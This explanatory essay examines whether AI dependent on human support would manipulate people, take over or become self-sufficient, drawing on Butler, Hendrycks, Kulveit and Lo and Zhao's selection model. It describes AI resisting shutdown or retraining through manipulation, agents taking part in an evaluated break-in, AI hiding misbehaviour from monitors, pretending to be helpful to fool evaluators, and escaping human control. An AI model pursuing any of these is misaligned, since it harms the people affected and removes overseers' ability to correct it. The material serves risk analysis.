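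An AI that could pay for its own computing might not need to manipulate anyone. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines an AI system that earns enough to cover its running costs and moves to new computers as needed, without a human sponsor. Early attempts at something similar have struggled. On the iLands platform, AI agents have to pay for their own computing. The Swedish news site Dagens PS (2026), in *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för "överlevnad"*, reports that 173 agents were dormant in September after running out of money. One agent, Wren, emailed a Long Island newspaper to offer it a 700-word article for 75 dollars. Wren's log for 29 September showed no earnings and enough resources for five more days. The company behind iLands counted more than 89,000 agents in early October, but this figure does not show how many were covering their costs.

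If AI agents became better at earning money, they could depend on people much as a shop depends on its customers. People would still be provisioning the AI, meaning supplying it with resources, but they would be trading by choice. The argument's third step, that an AI can get resources with less effort through provisioning than by force, could then be true without leading to manipulation.

An AI could also obtain support by threatening people, but this would warn them that it is hostile while they can still switch it off. Cowbirds can punish warblers because a warbler can do little to a cowbird in return. Blackmailing individuals in secret would be less risky for an AI than threatening a whole society.

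Agents can also steal what they want, without persuading anyone or launching an all-out attack. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI Security Institute also found that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Both cases were discovered, so neither shows that theft would work over the long term.

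### What manipulation would be for

An AI that needs people has a good reason not to kill them all, but it has less reason to manipulate them than the argument implies. For now, companies build chips and data centres of their own accord because they expect AI to make money.

Manipulation would be most useful where people might stop helping an AI, for example by shutting it down, retraining it or limiting what it can access. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks describes how AI agents might convince their overseers that off-switches are a liability, or make themselves essential to power grids and financial systems. Some might take on human traits to appeal to people's compassion, which could lead governments to grant them a right not to be deactivated.

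Hendrycks presents this as a hypothetical story, so it can't show how likely manipulation is. The campaign for GPT-4o suggests that compassion can delay a shutdown, though it did not prevent this one. Hendrycks also expects agents to manipulate people in ways that make human control over AI harder to recover, so his story doesn't treat manipulation as an alternative to losing control.

### How long the dependence could last

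The idea that dependent machines would treat people well goes back at least to 1863, when the English writer Samuel Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the editor of The Press in New Zealand. He predicted that machines would one day rule over people as people rule over horses and dogs, but he thought they "will treat us kindly" because they would need people to feed them, repair them and produce their young.

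Butler's comparison with farm animals shows how limited this kindness might be. People depended on sheep and ate them, although he claimed that the animals were happier for it. Farmers also depended on horses, but most stopped keeping them once tractors could do the work. Butler saw that machines might likewise stop needing people. He wrote that they would depend on people entirely until their "reproductive organs" developed, and that people were likely to help develop them. He did not think this dependence made people safe, and the letter ends by calling for the destruction of every machine, although it is hard to tell how seriously he meant any of it.

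Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years, and possibly within five. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he allows a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. He is sceptical partly because of delivery robots he saw on a university campus six years before the debate. They were simple and useful and seemed ready to spread everywhere, but they still haven't.

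The gap between the two forecasts depends heavily on how fast robot production grows. If factories made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled their output every year, in ten years they would be making about 10 million a year. They would have made about 20 million in total, which is close to the number of people that Cotra thinks AI needs now. If output doubled only every two years, the total would be about 1 million. Both totals would overstate how many people the robots could replace if each robot broke down after a week, as Lee fears, or could not do a person's job. Cotra also thinks a very capable AI might develop tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological, instead of humanoid robots.

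Hendrycks gives a reason to expect AI's dependence on humans to weaken even if no AI plans to escape it. He argues that companies that let AI make decisions with less supervision would outcompete more careful rivals. Suppose one company tells its agents not to break the law, while another tells them only not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options, so they will tend to do better, and companies will copy them more. When AI systems then develop their own successors, people will have less influence over what those successors are like.

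This process would remove human judgement from AI development well before it removed human miners and electricians. It also requires many generations of AI versions that differ, persist and compete. Today a few companies choose what to train at the frontier, partly based on what customers will pay for. That could favour AI that serves people well, or AI that merely appears to. In Lo and Zhao's mathematical model, selection can favour AI that benefits people, but only under certain conditions, including that people direct their support accurately.

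Under either forecast, AI will need people for some years. But the protection this gives people would weaken long before the need disappeared, because an AI that needs ten thousand people has much less reason to look after everyone else than one that needs fifty million.

### When provisioning pays for displacement

The argument treats relying on human support and displacing humans as alternatives, but an AI could do the first and then the second, using the support it gets from people to build what replaces them. Cotra acknowledges that AI systems could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into providing the infrastructure, perhaps in secret.

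*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a similar sequence without any bad intent. AI systems could design the first general-purpose robots and manage the people who build them. Those robots could then make parts, assemble more robots, build factories and power plants, and produce more chips. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes the same progression in space. A machine-run industry on Mars would at first import complex equipment from Earth and get bulk materials locally. According to the paper, the long-run logic of such a project is to reduce its dependence on Earth.

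If this is right, successful manipulation could shorten the dependence that was supposed to protect people. As an invented example, suppose that substitutes for people would cost ten times what an AI now receives in a year, and that the AI could spend a fifth of its support on them. It would then depend on people for 50 years. If it tripled its support by manipulating people, it could pay for the substitutes in about 17 years. Some of what the AI needed might be knowledge that money could not buy quickly, but more support would bring independence sooner unless something stopped the AI from spending it on substitutes.

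A queen of the ant *Lasius orientalis* relies on another species' workers only until her own daughters can replace them, whereas the barnacle *Sacculina* never stops needing its crab. An AI would resemble the ant queen more closely if substitutes for people were possible and worth building.

Substitutes for human workers might not be worth building for every task. Lee expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs while people do the rest, because a person who carries parts to a fixed robot costs less than a robot that can walk. If that lasted, an AI might have no reason to replace the people who did the last few per cent. But companies have a strong incentive to automate chip-making and AI research, and Cotra expects them to race to do so as soon as they can. The AI would not have to manipulate anyone to get these substitutes built.

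### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control of their future without any AI trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from a premise much like Butler's. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because these systems need people to run. Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages on what they want. States need taxpayers, which gives them a reason to listen to citizens. If AI did most of the work, these incentives would weaken.

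In the milder version of Kulveit and colleagues' account, people remain comfortable, perhaps through investments or a state income, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the more severe version, AI-driven businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people cannot afford necessities. Voters might try to use the state to prevent this, but companies that profited from AI could use their wealth to influence it. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could plausibly end in human extinction.

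Kulveit and colleagues describe a chain of conditional steps and do not show how likely the whole chain is. It could break, for example, if a state taxed AI profits and shared them widely even when it no longer needed its citizens' labour. But their work exposes a gap in the argument about dependent AI, which assumes that people lose out to an AI pursuing its own ends. In their account, people lose out to institutions that no longer need them. This could happen without manipulation, even while AI still depended on some people.

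### Likelier does not mean safer

The argument concludes that a misaligned AI that depends on humans is more likely to manipulate them than to displace them. If it is right, people have less reason to fear sudden extinction while AI still needs them. It does not show that misaligned AI is any less likely, or that manipulation would do little harm.

Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and stay firmly in control while still depending on people for essential physical tasks. In the society Lee imagines, people with earpieces carry out an AI's orders. They too would provide for an AI without being displaced, much as a crab survives while tending the eggs of the parasite *Sacculina*. Lee hopes that people would not put up with such a society.

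Dependence protects people mainly because they can withhold what an AI needs. Successful manipulation would remove that protection, since people would still be able to cut off the AI but would not want to. Manipulation could also be harder to notice than an attack, because people might believe that continuing to support the AI was their own idea.

### Where the comparison with parasites breaks down

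Parasites do not plan, and selection only favours what has already worked, so a fluke cannot give up some transmission today to become independent of ants in a century. An AI with foresight could accept a loss now for a gain later, and could change strategy without waiting for new generations. It might see that it needed people and treat them carefully, but it might also work to stop needing them. Foresight therefore supports the claim that a dependent AI would manipulate people rather than displace them, but undermines the assumption that it would stay dependent.

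Unlike a parasite, an AI also has developers, who choose what it learns and can train it not to deceive people. Manipulation is therefore less inevitable than the comparison with parasites implies. But developers can cause it by accident, for example by rewarding answers that people like. An AI could become manipulative without a long history of depending on people, so the absence of manipulation in earlier models is little reassurance.

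The biggest difference from parasites and their hosts is that people can change the AI. Frogs in Panama became better at resisting their fungus, but they could not alter it. People can retrain a model, restrict it, stop paying for it or pass laws against it, within a single lifetime. An AI that faced this risk would have more reason to avoid open conflict, which helps the case that it would use manipulation rather than force. It would also have more reason to hide the manipulation, or to influence the people who decide whether to retrain it. OpenAI could retire GPT-4o over its users' objections because the model ran on computers the company controlled. It could not have retired copies that had spread to other people's machines.

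## A model of AI lineages that need human support

Samuel Butler expected that machines that needed people would treat them kindly. Lo and Zhao built a mathematical model to find out when this would be true. The AI systems in it do not plan, but some spread faster than others, as some parasites do. The model shows when the systems that help people are among those that spread faster.

### Instances, lineages and shocks

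The individual in the model is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a reference model. Instances that inherit the same policy from one training cycle to the next form a lineage, such as a company's family of models. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, and lasts three months to a year.

In each generation, an instance either puts everything it earns into making more instances, which Lo and Zhao call self-directed behaviour, or spends a share *c* of its earnings on a service to people, such as public-health work. They call the second choice alignment, but the word describes only what an instance does, not its goals. The policy sets the probability *f* that an instance helps, which is also the share of the lineage's instances that help.

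In a normal generation, helpful instances leave fewer successors than self-directed ones, by the proportion *c*. Each generation also has a probability *p* of a shock that hits every instance in the lineage, because they share weights and infrastructure. The shock might be a fault in the weights, a failure of the energy supply or a coordinated shutdown. Instances then leave successors only if something restores them.

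People restore a helpful instance with probability *s*, the targeting accuracy, and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. If *s* is 1, they restore only helpful instances, and if *s* is one half, they are equally likely to restore either kind. A lineage may also have some ability to restore itself. Let *a* be that ability divided by people's ability to restore the lineage.

### How much helping selection favours

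Helping slows a lineage's growth in normal generations but protects it in a shock. Suppose that *p* is 0.02 and *c* is 0.1, people target perfectly, the lineage cannot restore itself, and each restored instance leaves one successor. The table shows five lineages over 98 normal generations and two shocks. Sizes are relative to a lineage that never helped and met no shocks.

| Share of instances that help | Size after the normal generations | Share that survives both shocks | Final size |
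|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.0037 |
| 20% | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.0055 |
| 30% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.0045 |
| All | 0.00003 | 1 | 0.00003 |

The lineage in which a fifth of instances help ends up about 170 times as large as the one in which all of them help. Helping works like insurance, and a lineage does best when only some of its instances help.

Because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, long-run success depends on the average logarithm of growth. Leaving out terms that *f* does not affect, this is

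*p* log[(1 − *s*) + *a* + (2*s* − 1)*f*] + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *cf*)

The first part rises with *f*, because helpful instances are more likely to be restored, and the second part falls. Their sum is largest at

*f*∗ = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)[(1 − *s*) + *a*]/(2*s* − 1)

or at 0 or 1 if the formula gives a value outside that range. The formula applies when *s* is above one half.

With perfect targeting and no self-repair, *f*∗ is *p*/*c*, or 0.20 in the example. Better restoration cannot raise it further, so rare shocks can sustain only a little helping. If a generation lasts a year, a *p* of 0.02 means one shock every 50 years on average.

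Mistakes by people lower the share *f*∗ quickly. It is about 0.08 at a targeting accuracy of 0.9, and selection favours no helping at all below an accuracy of about 0.855. Self-repair also lowers it. With perfect targeting, *f*∗ is about 0.10 for a lineage that can restore itself a tenth as well as people can. Helping disappears once the lineage can restore itself more than about 0.204 times as well as people can, even though people could still do it about five times as well.

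These results assume that instances in a lineage choose independently. If they all did the same thing in each generation, the lineage could not spread its risk by having some instances help and others not, and selection would favour either always helping or never helping. By Lo and Zhao's condition for this case, helping would survive in the example only if targeting accuracy were above about 0.994. Copies of one model may well act alike, so the results for independent choices could be too optimistic.

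People can also reward AI in normal generations, for example by paying for it. If a reward increases an instance's normal number of successors by a share *B*, a helpful instance gains (2*s* − 1)*B* more on average than a self-directed one, where *s* is the targeting accuracy. If this difference is at least *c*, every instance should help, no matter how rare the shocks are. With *s* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.1, a *B* of 0.125 is enough. The condition resembles Hamilton's rule, with 2*s* − 1 in place of relatedness.

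### Benefits that every lineage shares

Helpful AI might make people healthier and more numerous, so that they could restore more AI. But a self-directed lineage would benefit just as much without helping, like a larva that leaves the others in its fish to do the manipulating. The helpful lineage would give up some growth without gaining any advantage over its rivals, so selection would not favour helping. In the model, *f*∗ is therefore zero when *s* is one half, even if AI cannot survive without people.

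Helpful AI survives only if people favour it over other AI, but it takes effort to find out which AIs are helpful. Lo and Zhao model this with two inherited types of people, those who support only helpful AIs and those who support any AI. If everyone shares the benefits of helpful AI equally, the selective people make this effort for no extra benefit and leave fewer descendants. They eventually die out, and helpful AI disappears with them.

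Targeting can survive if the people who do it keep some of the benefit and enough people take part. In the example without self-repair, selection favours any helping only if at least about 71 per cent of people target perfectly, because the rest are right only half the time.

This part of the model seems the least realistic. Human generations last 25 to 30 years, and people can change how they choose AI much faster. Governments could also pay inspectors out of taxes, as they do for many other public goods. Careful evaluation of AI does benefit people who did not contribute to it, but inheritance is a poor guide to how societies handle such problems.

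### When a lineage needs less help

A lineage could use resources for its own repair instead of for helping people. In cases like the example, selection favours only the option that gives more protection for the same resources, so if self-repair became slightly more productive than helping, the selected share of helpful instances would drop straight to zero.

Dependence can also weaken without new technology. Suppose that people's total capacity for restoration is fixed, that they target it perfectly, and that *a* is 0.05, so that 15 per cent of instances help. If the AI population grows fivefold, people can do only a fifth as much for each instance. This raises *a* to 0.25, and helping disappears. The loss is permanent if AI can keep growing without people. Otherwise, shocks repeatedly shrink the AI population, and helping may return.

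### Enough helping for people to survive

Selection can favour some helping but still not enough. In the model, each unit of helpful activity adds an amount β₊ to human population growth, and each unit of self-directed activity subtracts β₋. Both effects become stronger as AI becomes more common relative to people. If they can grow without limit, people need the share of helpful instances to exceed

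β₋/(β₊ + β₋)

If helping does as much good as self-direction does harm, at least half of all instances must help to offset the harm. In the example, however, the selected share of helpers is never above 0.20, which would be enough only if each unit of helpful activity did more than four times as much good as a unit of self-directed activity does harm. If the share is too low and AI can outgrow people without their support, the human population falls towards zero even though some instances still help.

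Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, AI that depends totally on humans (*a* = 0) does not drive them to extinction. A shrinking human population can restore less AI, so each shock cuts the AI population further. AI then does less harm, which keeps human numbers from falling to zero. In one simulation, people needed 32 per cent of AI instances to help them, but only 20 per cent did. The human population shrank, AI collapsed, people recovered, and then AI began to grow again.

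This resembles the way many infections fade when hosts become scarce. When *a* is zero, *f*∗ does not depend on human numbers, so a scarcity of people does not make the AI any more helpful. The proof also does not show how far the human population might fall before it recovers. In the model, the population can recover from any size above zero, but a real population of a few thousand might lose the skills to run a chip factory, or die out in a bad decade.

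If AI can restore itself to some extent, luck can decide the outcome. When there are more people to restore AI, helping them benefits a lineage more, and more help lets the human population grow. Decline reinforces itself in the same way. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point and changed only the timing of the shocks. In 52 per cent of the simulations, the share of helpful instances reached the level people needed within ten human generations. In the two runs they describe in detail, people survived the one with five shocks in the first human generation and died out in the one with a single shock. The early shocks held AI back while the human population grew.

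### Penalties and pretending

At present people can choose which AI to restore, refuse to deploy AI that seems self-directed, or limit its computing power. Lo and Zhao represent these last two measures as a penalty on the AI's growth. They also add a self-directed kind of AI that uses resources to look helpful, and another kind that uses resources to spread outside human control.

In their example, helping reduces growth by 10 per cent, looking helpful by 15 per cent and escaping by 20 per cent. Evaluators misjudge a tenth of the helpful and self-directed instances. The table shows the growth of each kind relative to self-directed AI without a penalty.

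| Penalty | Self-directed | Helpful | Looks helpful | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Helpful AI grows fastest only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. With a weaker penalty, self-directed AI grows fastest. A stronger penalty favours AI that only looks helpful, because the evaluators sometimes punish helpful instances by mistake but never catch those that are pretending. In an experiment cited by Lo and Zhao, researchers penalised AI models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning, and under strong pressure the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

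The upper limit on the penalty depends heavily on the error rate. If evaluators misjudged 5 per cent of instances instead of 10, the limit would disappear, and helpful AI would grow fastest at any penalty above about 11 per cent. But if looking helpful took fewer resources than helping, no penalty would make helping the best strategy.

Penalties also stop working once AI can spread without human permission, although the effects take time to show. In further simulations, human control first made most instances helpful and then ended. The share of helpful instances still averaged at least 0.87 over the next human generation, but selection was moving it towards values between 0.20 and 0.48. It took a median of 12 to 45 human generations, which is centuries, to come close to those values. AI that looked safe soon after control ended could therefore be slowly becoming much less helpful. But developers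 will redesign AI many times over such a period, so the model's long-run predictions may never have time to come true.

### Manipulation in the model

In this model, an instance can manipulate people only by fooling evaluators. The nearest equivalent to other kinds of manipulation is a fall in targeting accuracy, *s*, which would happen if self-directed AI persuaded people that it was helping them and they restored it more often. In the example without self-repair, a drop in *s* from 1 to 0.9 would cut the share of helpful instances from 0.20 to 0.08. But *s* is the same for every lineage, so a lineage that misled people would gain no advantage over other lineages, and the model cannot predict whether manipulation would spread.

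Suppose we extend the model so that an instance can spend a share *d* of its resources on seeming helpful. People cannot tell it from an instance that helps, so they restore both equally often after a shock. If *d* is smaller than *c*, the manipulative instance leaves more successors in every normal generation, so manipulation replaces helping. With a *d* of 0.05 and perfect targeting otherwise, the formula gives a lineage in which 40 per cent of instances manipulate people and none help.

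Lo and Zhao exclude this possibility by assuming that pretenders can fool the tests for deployment but not the people who later decide what to restore. The campaign that brought back GPT-4o is a reason to doubt that assumption, because users' attachment to a model may not reflect how much it benefits them.

Adding manipulation to the model partly supports the argument that a dependent AI would manipulate people rather than displace them. If manipulation lets a lineage win human support with fewer resources, self-repair has to be more productive before selection favours it. In the example, halving the resources needed to win support doubles the productivity that self-repair would need. But the lineages in the model respond only to immediate benefits, so the model cannot show whether an AI with foresight would use human support to end its dependence.

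### Assumptions and unmeasured numbers

The model uses β₊ and β₋ to represent AI's effects on human population growth but does not explain how those effects arise. It also assumes that all self-directed activity does harm. An instance that earned money by selling useful software and spent all of it on copies of itself would count as self-directed, though it might do people no harm. If β₋ were zero, people would survive with no helpful AI. Population growth is also a poor measure of how well people live, because a large, growing population that AI closely controlled would count as a success.

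Nobody has measured the main quantities. To see how much they matter, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they chose, assuming no self-repair and unlimited AI influence. In 2.4 per cent of the combinations, selection favoured enough helping for humans to survive. Adding a reward of 20 per cent in normal generations (*B* = 0.2) raised this to 36 per cent. More favourable ranges for all the main quantities raised it to 99.7 per cent. Lo and Zhao warn that these figures are not probabilities of real outcomes. The chance of a shock is especially uncertain, because they know of no record of events that match their definition.

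The results suggest measuring things such as how accurately people tell helpful AI from the rest and how far AI can recover from failures alone. They also suggest that ordinary rewards matter more than rare rescues. Companies and their customers provide most of these rewards today, but Lo and Zhao acknowledge that their model leaves out the organisations that build and deploy AI.

### Other models of humans and AI

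In 2026, other researchers published models of mutualism between people and AI, a relationship that benefits both. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, treats the relationship as a bargain over resources. He uses how well off people were before AI as the benchmark, rather than whether they survive.

Suppose an AI that cares nothing for people would lose a fraction *D* of its output without their cooperation. It would then give up at most a share *D* of the resources to keep that cooperation. If AI doubles what people can get from the same resources, people need half the resources to be as well off as before, so a bargain can benefit both sides only if *D* is above one half. Even full dependence does not guarantee people half the resources. An AI in a strong bargaining position could give them just enough to keep them working, or what they would have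 if negotiations failed, whichever was more.

Mohseni also shows that dependence protects only people whom the AI cannot replace with other people. If several identical groups could supply what the AI needs, each would get no more than it would without a deal. A chip manufacturer without rivals might therefore have great influence over an AI, while the miners who supply the manufacturer's materials might have little.

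Mohseni's result on competing AI variants is similar to Lo and Zhao's. If variants that keep more resources spread faster, one that gives nothing to people will displace one that shares, unless the expected penalty for giving nothing is at least as large as the share given away. For example, if the sharing variants give people a fifth of their resources and monitors catch half of the variants that give nothing, the penalty must be at least 40 per cent of a caught variant's resources. Mohseni assumes, but does not show, that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable.

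*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) instead uses equations to model how human wellbeing, AI development, governance and conflict change together. In simulations from 1,225 starting points, 52.5 per cent ended in coexistence, 40.5 per cent in domination by AI and 7 per cent in a state that brought little benefit. The result depended mainly on how developed AI was at the start. AI came to dominate without governance, but too much governance held back useful development. The percentages are shares of a grid of starting points, not forecasts. The finding that governance stabilises the system is also partly assumed, because the equations treat governance as a stabilising force.

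Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) take a more practical approach in *The Ecology of AI Risk*, deriving three indicators of AI risk from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems.

People also depend on AI, and those who rely on it may lose the ability to do without it. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models how skills fade as people delegate more work to AI. The model, calibrated to education, medicine, navigation and aviation, has a critical threshold for the loss of human capability.

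Lo and Zhao assume that people can restrain AI only to the extent that they can manage without it. In their model, independent people usually leave fewer children than dependent people, but only independent people leave children after a severe AI failure. Selection therefore favours a share of independent people equal to the chance of such a failure in each human generation, divided by the proportion by which independence otherwise reduces the number of children. If the chance is 5 per cent and the reduction is 30 per cent, about 17 per cent of people stay independent. As AI becomes more reliable, fewer people keep the skills they would need to control it. In one of their examples, penalties are strong enough to make AI helpful only if more than 40 per cent of people are independent.
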